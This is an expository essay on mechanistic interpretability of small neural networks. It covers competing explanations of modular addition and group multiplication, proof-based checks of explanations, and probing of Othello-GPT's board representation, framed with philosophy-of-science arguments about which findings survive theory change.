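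The left side contains half of the summed angle, and the right side is the clock's score. Each neuron has its own φ, with its input wave shifted by φ and its output wave by almost exactly 2φ. Across neurons, these shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Each neuron therefore contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and a few hundred rectangles come close to the exact integral. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers and used it to prove bounds on the MLP's error.

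They also explained a puzzling result. The scores of supposed pizza networks, taken as a whole, are closer to the clock formula than to the pizza formula, because these networks also use frequencies twice as high as their main ones to help with pairs on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such companion circles, but thought that they hardly affected the final answers. By their formula, each companion circle adds a multiple of:

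−cos(2πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

In the example with p = 7, suppose this has 0.4 times the weight of the main circle:

| Pair | Main circle alone | With the companion circle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The scores for right answers now barely depend on a − b, although the network still averages points and never multiplies one input by the other. Even a fit to the clock formula well above 81% is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the clock algorithm.

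### One template for both algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that clocks and pizzas are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

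The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, and a prime has none. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace the exact sets with approximate ones, made of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. With p = 7, suppose the right answer is 1, and that for each frequency the network favours the three numbers closest to 1 on that circle:

| Frequency | Favoured answers |
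|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6 |

Only 1 appears in every row, so it has the highest total when the network adds the scores. The template doesn't specify how the network computes which numbers to favour. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the clock and the pizza are different implementations of the same template.

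McCracken and colleagues proved that for a modulus n, a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. They then counted frequencies in networks with moduli of very different sizes and found that the number grew roughly logarithmically. The result could easily have been different, since networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn about n/2 frequencies. They don't know why adding trainable embeddings or more layers reduces the number so much, and their theorem doesn't explain it. They also replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves, which left accuracy unchanged across many training settings.

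The proposal is plausible but very permissive. The group first expected networks to use exact remainders when the modulus had suitable factors. Networks with n = 66 did prefer frequencies that match the factors of 66, but they often learned only one of these alongside several other frequencies, and the neurons for both kinds looked much the same. The group then loosened the hypothesis to cover both kinds. A network that sums a few well-chosen waves will generally fit the template, so evidence for it does little to show whether the network multiplies or averages.

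### Whether learned attention produces a clock

In McCracken and colleagues' account, the clock and the pizza could still be two different circuits. Several of the same researchers soon argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that both kinds of transformer use the same circuit, and that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice.

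They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the pre-ReLU activations of all neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points for different inputs filled a disc. This is expected if the networks average two points on a circle, because the midpoint can be anywhere inside it. If the networks added the angles instead, every point would lie on the edge. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. With both learned and fixed attention, most neurons peaked where a and b were nearly equal, as in the pizza algorithm.

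Networks that received the two embeddings side by side differed by keeping the two positions separate, which takes four dimensions and gives a shape like the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a flattened version of this shape, so they think all the designs follow the same general plan.

The disc in the released clock network is the best evidence for Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' claim, since Zhong and colleagues had classified that same network as a clock. Their theorem that a clock can't occur is less persuasive. It assumes that each first-layer neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b before the ReLU, which excludes the products that a clock needs. The theorem therefore depends on evidence that real neurons fit this description. Most do, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in networks with learned attention also respond to the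 summed angle. They conclude that attention does some multiplication, but not enough for the whole computation.

Their fits and the earlier ones can also both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Nanda and colleagues used products of waves to describe neuron activations measured after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of simple waves produces such products.

The older measures still partly separate networks with learned attention from those with fixed attention. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated gradient symmetry for all possible inputs and answers, the results for the two kinds overlapped but differed considerably. Distance irrelevance differed less. If the supposed clock network does average the points, it must also remove the effect of a − b before computing the final scores. Companion circles can do this in networks with fixed attention, but the disc alone doesn't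 show whether they do it here. The evidence suggests that most of the first layer works like a pizza, with attention contributing a little of the multiplication that a clock requires.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that receive the sum of the two embeddings and so couldn't use the clock algorithm. They trained one with ReLU units, then replaced the ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, roughly chance level, with x or x³. The absolute value in the pizza algorithm therefore isn't essential, since other functions that treat x and −x alike work too. Squaring changes the extra factor from |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| to its square, which is 0.39 for the inputs 3 and 5.

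He and colleagues also calculated the scores for a network that uses all frequencies equally. With squared units, the right answer scores highest, with smaller peaks at 2a and 2b. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the relative scores are 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for 2a and 2b (6 and 3 modulo 7), and −1 for the others. This prediction is more specific than those the earlier formulas gave for a single frequency, because it includes which wrong answers should score closest to the right one.

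Another rival explanation is that the weights follow square waves rather than cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy as they get wider. A cosine explains about 81% of the variation in a square wave, so a moderately good cosine fit wouldn't rule out square waves. However, cosines fitted the weights almost perfectly in the networks that He and colleagues trained.

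Other researchers still describe these networks differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits the 2025 work with unifying all known addition algorithms, while *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) lists the clock and the pizza as two different mechanisms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard network as a clock. These descriptions summarize earlier work and do not report new tests.

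*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a method that might help, because it compares two networks without first identifying their algorithms. The method alters parts of one network that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the variants resemble the original more than the other network does. On a simple task with six hand-built algorithms, it gave graded results. The four algorithms based on sorting resembled one another far more than they resembled the two based on counting. Graded results would suit networks that seem to use mostly the pizza algorithm and a little of the clock algorithm.

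### What survived each change

An explanation's match with a network can survive a change of theory in three senses:

- **The readings survive** if researchers who repeat the measurements get the same results, whatever they think the results mean.
- **The predictive success survives** if the old explanation's predictions still come true.
- **The interpretation survives** if researchers still think that the network carries out the proposed algorithm in the proposed place.

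The parts of the 2023 explanation by Nanda and colleagues fared differently:

| Part of the explanation | Readings | Predictive success | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network places numbers on circles | Many later studies found circles | Removing a main frequency does great damage | Widely accepted, but not for every network |
| Scores follow cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) | The 95% fit stands | Good for whole networks, worse for single circles | Now one term in a longer formula |
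| The network adds angles by multiplying waves | Products do appear after the ReLU | Fails for networks with fixed attention | Disputed even for learned attention |

The measurements have held up better than the explanations. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found circular structure and calls it a robust regularity. Researchers can use these measurements even if they disagree about what produced the structure.

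But the readings depend on a choice of waves. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, an earlier study of modular multiplication found that networks used "all frequencies", with no clear pattern. But multiplication looks like addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* therefore uses waves that run through the powers in order. A signal with only a few frequencies in one ordering can have many in another, so researchers may fail to find a simple pattern only because they chose the wrong waves.

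Some predictions still hold because they don't depend on the disputed step. Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track the network's hidden progress during training. When they kept only those frequencies, performance on new pairs began to improve well before the full network's did. This measure works equally well whether the network multiplies waves or averages points.

### Fresnel's equations and discarded theories

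Philosophers disagree about how much should survive when scientists replace a theory. According to the pessimistic induction, many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's successful theories probably will too. Larry Laudan's examples include the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. This is a standard objection to the no-miracles argument, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapted to neural networks.

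John Worrall replied with structural realism. As *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) explains, he distinguished the mathematical structure of a theory, which tends to survive, from the things the theory says exist, which scientists often abandon. His main example comes from the physics of light. In the 1820s, Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. For one polarisation, and ignoring the sign, the ratio of the reflected wave's amplitude to the incoming wave's is:

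sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Here i is the angle of the incoming ray and r is the angle of the ray that enters the material, both measured from the perpendicular. When light falls almost straight onto ordinary glass, i is about 1.5 times r, so the ratio is 0.2 and the glass reflects about 4% of the light. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether. James Clerk Maxwell later described it as an electromagnetic wave, and physicists eventually gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations follow unchanged from Maxwell's theory.

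The cosine of a + b − c is the closest thing in modular addition to Fresnel's equations. It appears in the clock formula, the pizza formula and the integral that Yip and colleagues found. Unlike Fresnel's equations, it gained an extra factor between successive explanations, which makes a measurable difference.

A structural realist can say that Fresnel was right about how light behaves but wrong about what it is. By contrast, nobody disputes what the parts of a neural network are, because researchers can read every weight and activation. The clock and the pizza differ in how the steps fit together, which is a matter of structure. Later explanations mostly kept the structure linking inputs to scores, but kept much less of the structure of the steps in between. Structural realism therefore gives little reason to trust claims that a network uses a particular algorithm.

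In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell's structuralism that if a theory specifies only that relations with a certain structure exist, almost any collection with enough members will satisfy it. Unrestricted alignment maps have the same problem. The circles in modular addition avoid it, because researchers found them with a fixed transform and then showed that removing them ruins the network's performance.

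The pessimistic induction fits this case less well than it might seem to. A new explanation refutes an old one only if they disagree about the same networks. Zhong and colleagues refuted the general claim that networks learn modular addition as a clock, but not Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network. Yip and colleagues filled in a missing step, and McCracken and colleagues described the existing algorithms more abstractly. Only Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues directly contradict an earlier account of a particular network, and they disagree about how that network combines the two numbers, not whether it uses circles. A handful of papers on one task, some by overlapping groups, is also a very small sample for an induction.

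Kyle Stanford's worry about explanations that nobody has thought of yet is more relevant. Most of the ablations from early 2023 would have given much the same results in a pizza network, but nobody had yet described the pizza algorithm, so nobody could see that the tests didn't rule it out. A pattern in how confident the network was eventually distinguished the two algorithms. Researchers can look for such patterns without having a rival in mind, for example by taking the 5% of variation that the clock formula missed and plotting it against a − b.

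## Two accounts of networks that multiply group elements

Addition modulo p is the simplest of a large family of tasks that involve combining elements of a group. A group is a set whose elements combine in pairs to give elements of the same set. One element changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and in a longer chain it doesn't matter which neighbours you combine first. In 2023, two teams trained the same kind of network to combine elements of the same groups, and published conflicting explanations of how it worked. A third team later merged the explanations and tested the combined explanation by turning it into a mathematical proof.

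### Rearranging three objects

The ways of rearranging three objects form a group with six elements. We can name each one by what it does to the row ABC, so BAC swaps the first two objects and ACB swaps the last two. Multiplying two rearrangements means carrying out the right-hand one and then the left-hand one. For BAC × ACB, swapping the last two objects gives ACB, and then swapping the first two gives CAB. The product in the opposite order is BCA, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

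The network receives two group elements, x and y, and scores every element of the group as a possible product. Most of the experiments used S5, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, which gives 14,400 pairs. Each neuron in the single hidden layer adds a number that depends on x to one that depends on y, then applies a ReLU. Each score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. An explanation has to account for how the network finds products using these operations.

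### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network stands for each element with a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. For three objects, a 1 in row i and column j can mean that the object in place j moves to place i:

| BAC | ACB | Their product, CAB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
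| 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

The network then scores each answer c:

score(c) = trace(M(x) · M(y) · M(c)⁻¹)

M(c)⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it puts every object back in place, so the trace is 3, its highest possible value.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, networks use irreducible representations, which are sets of matrices that can't be broken down into smaller ones. The 3×3 matrices above can be broken down into a constant and a set of 2×2 matrices that rotate and flip an equilateral triangle. Each 2×2 matrix has a trace 1 lower than that of the corresponding 3×3 matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and their algorithm is the clock.

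Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network used two representations, one made of 4×4 matrices and the other a single number that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The trace formula explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only the part of the scores it explained reduced the loss by 70%. They could also read the product's 4×4 matrix from the neurons almost perfectly. When they removed it, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than scoring all answers equally (4.79). Removing the parts that depended on x or y alone made no difference. They found similar patterns in seven groups and two network designs but didn't explain how the ReLU neurons multiply the larger matrices.

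### Tracking cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except for the single-number representation. They explained the network using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, ABC and BAC form a subgroup because both leave the last place alone. Multiplying each element of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset, a shifted copy of the subgroup. Multiplying on the left gives the rearrangements that put C in a particular place, and multiplying on the right gives those that put a particular object last.

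Two neurons can together detect whether the product puts C first. The rearrangement y moves C to some place p, and x then moves whatever is in some place q to the front, so C ends up first exactly when p = q. Since p depends only on which coset contains y, and q only on which coset contains x, one neuron can compute ReLU(p − q) and the other ReLU(q − p). If either is active, C isn't first, and the network raises the scores of all answers that put C elsewhere. For BAC × ACB, p and q are both 2, so both neurons are inactive. Similar neurons for every object and place identify the whole product.

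Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the rearrangements of six objects. They compared each neuron with every subgroup (S5 has 156). Most neurons received almost exactly the same number for all elements of a coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it only to 98% and 99% in the other two.

### Why the same evidence fitted both

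In the example, the trace is the number of objects that c and the true product put in the same place. The permutations that put a given object in a given place form a coset, so the trace is also the number of these cosets that contain both c and the true product. A network that counts shared cosets would therefore produce the matrix scores exactly. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

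The example's neurons don't quite count cosets, because p − q can be 2 as well as 1. Leaving out a constant, adding up all of them for BAC × ACB gives:

| Answer | ABC | BAC | ACB | CBA | CAB | BCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace formula | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Coset neurons | −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The trace formula explains 80% of the variation in the second row, even though the neurons multiply only by fixed weights. Keeping only that 80% widens the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score from 2 to about 2.7, so the loss would fall, as it did for Chughtai and colleagues. Recovering the product's matrix from the neurons is also weak evidence for their account. The last layer only adds up neurons, so if the scores depend on that matrix, it must be present in weighted sums of the neurons, however they produced it.

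The matrix account gives no reason to expect constant values within cosets. The coset account is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify the numbers that stand for p and q, and some choices would work badly. If the places had the values 1, 1.01 and 5, for example, the neurons would barely respond to some wrong answers.

Stander and colleagues also supported their account with interventions. If the neurons work by cancelling two numbers, then reversing the sign of one number should ruin the network, while reversing both should do no harm. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, since |p − q| is zero only when p = q. All of this happened. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except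 itself and the element that changes nothing, so its networks can't use the coset algorithm. The table gives accuracy except where it says loss:

| Intervention | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use an absolute value (change in loss) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.071 to 0.0045 |
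| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect on the S5 networks as on the networks for modular addition. The addition networks serve as null networks, so these results would be likely even if the coset account were false. A defender could reply that the addition networks aren't null, since McCracken and colleagues later argued that they use approximate cosets. Even so, the interventions can't show that the S5 networks use exact cosets. The direct observation that neurons take constant values on cosets is better evidence for the account.

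### Combining the accounts

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices determine the numbers that the coset account does not specify. The corners of an equilateral triangle can stand for the three places. The 2×2 matrices then move the corners as the rearrangements move objects between places. Measured along a suitable direction, the corners are equally spaced, like the 1, 2 and 3 that the example used for p and q. Each neuron therefore compares the positions of two corners along a single direction. Its inputs are constant on cosets because they depend only on which corner a rearrangement picks out, and they belong to one representation because that representation's matrices move the corners.

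The combined account also requires that all neurons for a representation use the same direction, and that every pair of corners have a neuron, or several whose weights add up to the same total. The triangle needs 9 neurons and the 4×4 representation of S5 needs 25. If a network meets both requirements, the gap between right and wrong answers is the same for every pair of inputs.

This also explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned one 4×4 representation of S5 much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs at least 100 neurons because the smallest set of points its matrices rearrange has ten members, compared with five for the more common one.

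### Turning an explanation into a proof

A good explanation should make it easier to guarantee what a network will do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to grade explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

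To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from the weights. Whatever the explanation leaves out, the program assumes that it does as much harm as it could. This amounts to an ablation with the worst possible replacement values, so nobody has to choose between zeros and averages. The table gives average results for four of their 102 proof strategies:

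| Method | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but add up the errors more crudely | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Separating the paths cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation better. But the last two rows differ mainly in how the proof handles sums, so a low guarantee can also come from a crude proof.

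Wu and colleagues tested their combined account with a program that builds an idealised network following the account exactly. The program finds the gap between this network's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one, using a single input because the gap is the same for all of them. For each pair of inputs, it then calculates how far the real network's scores could depart from the ideal ones. If the gap is 2 and the departures could shrink it by at most 1.5, the real network must be right, but if they could shrink it by 2.5, the program counts the pair as wrong.

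They ran the program on 100 networks trained on S5, whose true accuracy averaged 100%. It took 0.75 seconds per network, not counting the time needed to work out the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and 0% for roughly half. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

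These networks are almost always right, so a guarantee of 0% means that either the explanation doesn't fit the network or the proof is too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the combined account. In some, the direction varied between neurons, and in others, pairs of corners were missing. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. The account did worse on another group, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, where 78% of networks departed from it.

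The coset account's failure is harder to interpret because its program has to assume the worst case for everything the account leaves open. The program would probably give a poor guarantee even if the account were correct but incomplete. Wu and colleagues accept that a poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, and that some of their own assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

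### What a proof can confirm

Unlike a faithfulness score, a proof covers every input, and a false explanation can't inflate its result, because the program must return a valid minimum whatever explanation it receives. A proof can also expose gaps that other tests miss. All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams had reported, and Wu and colleagues learned only from the failed proofs that they didn't understand many of the networks.

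But the program's proof is about the network's outputs. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without explaining how it works, so the evidence for an explanation has to come from how much computation it saves in the proof. Sometimes that saving has little to do with the steps the network takes. For example, the second method in the table above shortens the proof by using a mathematical fact about attention: if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones. The network doesn't simplify sequences when it computes an answer.

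The proof for S5 gives more information about the network's internals, because it works only if the real weights are close to the idealised ones. A tight guarantee would be very unlikely if the combined account were wrong about those weights, so it strongly confirms that part of the account. But the proof doesn't determine how people should describe the weights. Wu and colleagues also describe the same circuit as a boundary that separates the matrix for "no change" from all the others, and the proof would work equally well under that description. The proof also guarantees only that answers are right, not that the network is confident in them. When Wu and colleagues adapted the method to bound the loss, they got no meaningful result.

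It is unclear whether the method can work for large networks. A proof has to allow for small unexplained errors building up, even if they mostly cancel in practice. In one case, Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. People have also written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle for larger models. That paper applies the approach to crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but share features across several layers. It leaves a formal proof for part of the attention layer to future work.

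*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies whether training leads networks to the irreducible representations of any finite group. The matrix account and the combined account both involve these representations, so a positive answer would support what they share without showing that networks multiply matrices.

### When two interpretations count as the same

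Disputes like this one are hard to settle partly because researchers have no agreed test for whether two explanations differ. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. They count two interpretations as approximately equivalent if every network that implements either one is within a chosen distance of a network that implements the other.

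By this standard, the matrix and coset descriptions of a neuron's weights are different, even though the trained S5 networks fit both. Wu and colleagues point out that a neuron could use the trace as its input weights. This fits the matrix description, but the trace is highest only for the identity element, which changes nothing, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any useful subgroup.

Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, using altered variants of each network that behave the same. In each round, they check whether each of the two networks has internal activations closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network:

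congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here n is the number of rounds, and s is the number of times, out of 2n comparisons, that a network was closer to its own variant. If this happens half the time, the activations don't distinguish the two networks and the congruity is 1. If it always happens, the congruity is 0.

In a test with six hand-built algorithms, 600 networks checked whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the two counting algorithms.

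They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. These results agree with the earlier studies but aren't independent of them, because Sun and Toneva made their variants by altering components outside the circuits those studies had found.

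A third experiment compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next word or symbol. Congruity was 0.48 over all predictions and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar. The method might therefore help researchers find simpler tasks that a model handles similarly to a complicated one.

The definition still depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that, if the maps are unrestricted, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. All those algorithms, including the matrix and coset algorithms, would then count as nearly the same interpretation.

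## The Othello network and the reading of beliefs from internal states

Besides explaining how a network computes its answers, researchers make claims about what it represents, and they usually support these claims with probes. The standard example is a network trained on the board game Othello. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers uses it to illustrate how people might read beliefs from AI systems' internal states.

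### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so anyone who has only the list of moves must work out which discs are now black and which are white.

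Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5, and learned to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

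Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the activations. The best linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% they misclassified on a network with random weights. (Always answering "empty" would misclassify 47%.) Non-linear probes, with a hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7% of squares on the trained network and 25.4% on the random one. This difference shows that the non-linear probes' accuracy didn't come from the probes alone, and that training had clearly made the board much easier to recover. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form.

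The probes didn't show that the network uses the board information they decoded. To test this, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different board, for example with one white disc turned black. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onward, because unedited activations would bring back information about the old board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for including an illegal move and one for missing a legal one. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edits, compared with 2.68 without them.

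### Relabelling the squares as "mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then worked almost perfectly. The relation between the two sets of labels explains why:

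| Player to move | Disc is | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

This is the XOR pattern, so no weighted sum of the first two columns gives the third. If the four cases are about equally common, a linear probe trained in the usual way will get the colour right only about half the time. A probe that identified every empty square but only half the disc colours would misclassify about 23.5% of squares, which is close to the error rate of the linear probes for black and white. A non-linear probe can compute XOR.

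The table gives the lowest error rate that each team found in any layer of the trained network:

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

Nanda and colleagues' null network is harder to interpret, because probes on it classified only 34–37% of squares correctly, and always answering "empty" should do better than that. A more useful comparison is the 61.8% accuracy the researchers got by always choosing the most common state for each square at each point in the game.

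The new probes also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to the activations at every layer. These are the average errors per position for both teams:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear probe, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Non-linear probe, boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
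| Linear probe, change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear probe, remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Linear probe, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Most of the earlier findings held after the relabelling. Researchers could still recover the board with the original probes, and editing the represented board still changed the predicted moves. But Li and colleagues' conclusion that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way" did not hold. In the terms used for modular addition, the relabelling overturned part of the interpretation but left the readings and the predictive success intact. A linear probe can therefore also fail because the researcher tested for the wrong variable.

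The edits fit both sets of labels equally well. On Black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine", so both sets predict the same new moves. The evidence for the relative labels comes from the accuracy of the linear probes and from the network's attention heads, some of which attend only to one player's moves.

Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the network doesn't always choose legal moves by first working out the board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. The result was similar when they required only the squares that mattered for the legal moves to be correct. Since editing the internal board representation still worked in late positions, they suspect that the network has several circuits for choosing moves,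 some of which don't need the whole board.

Later work has reproduced the main result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that they all learned the board's layout and similar features of it. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, again reached 99% accuracy with linear probes for the relative labels. They then trained a more structured probe, which learns one vector for each square and one for each state and combines them. It was equally accurate with just over half the parameters, and edits based on it also worked. They could derive the linear probes from it almost exactly. The 192 separate directions may therefore be a simplified view of something more organised, and we can't tell which description is better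 just because both predict the board accurately and support successful edits.

### How much a probe's score means

A probe can score well without finding anything that the network has computed, because the input may already give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this by training a separate predictor on a simple description of the input. Its accuracy is the floor, and the highest accuracy possible from the full input is the ceiling. The probe's score then becomes:

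share of headroom = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the floor predictor uses information about who placed each disc and how long ago, but does not compute which discs changed colour. The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board.

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
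| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a predictor that doesn't use the network's internal states, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks captured discs. The relative labels do very well in the same comparison. The figure of 0.45 is probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original teams did. It would be about 0.9 with the accuracy that Li and colleagues reported and the same baseline.

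Garg applied the same test to probes that supposedly read facts about the user from a chatbot's activations. The probes identified age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy, but these attributes could be predicted from the wording of the conversations alone with 92–98% accuracy. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't show whether the chatbot represents its user.

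Probes for whether a statement is true did better. Researchers trained some of them on comparisons of numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish translations, where they were right 97% of the time. A predictor that used only the wording did no better than chance. Something other than wording must have carried over between the topics, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

### A board built from many local rules

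Othello-GPT seems to work out the state of the board by combining many rules that each apply to a small part of it. It can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game does, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work, a neuron in an early layer that is active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs beside it. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so other parts of the network must sometimes correct it.

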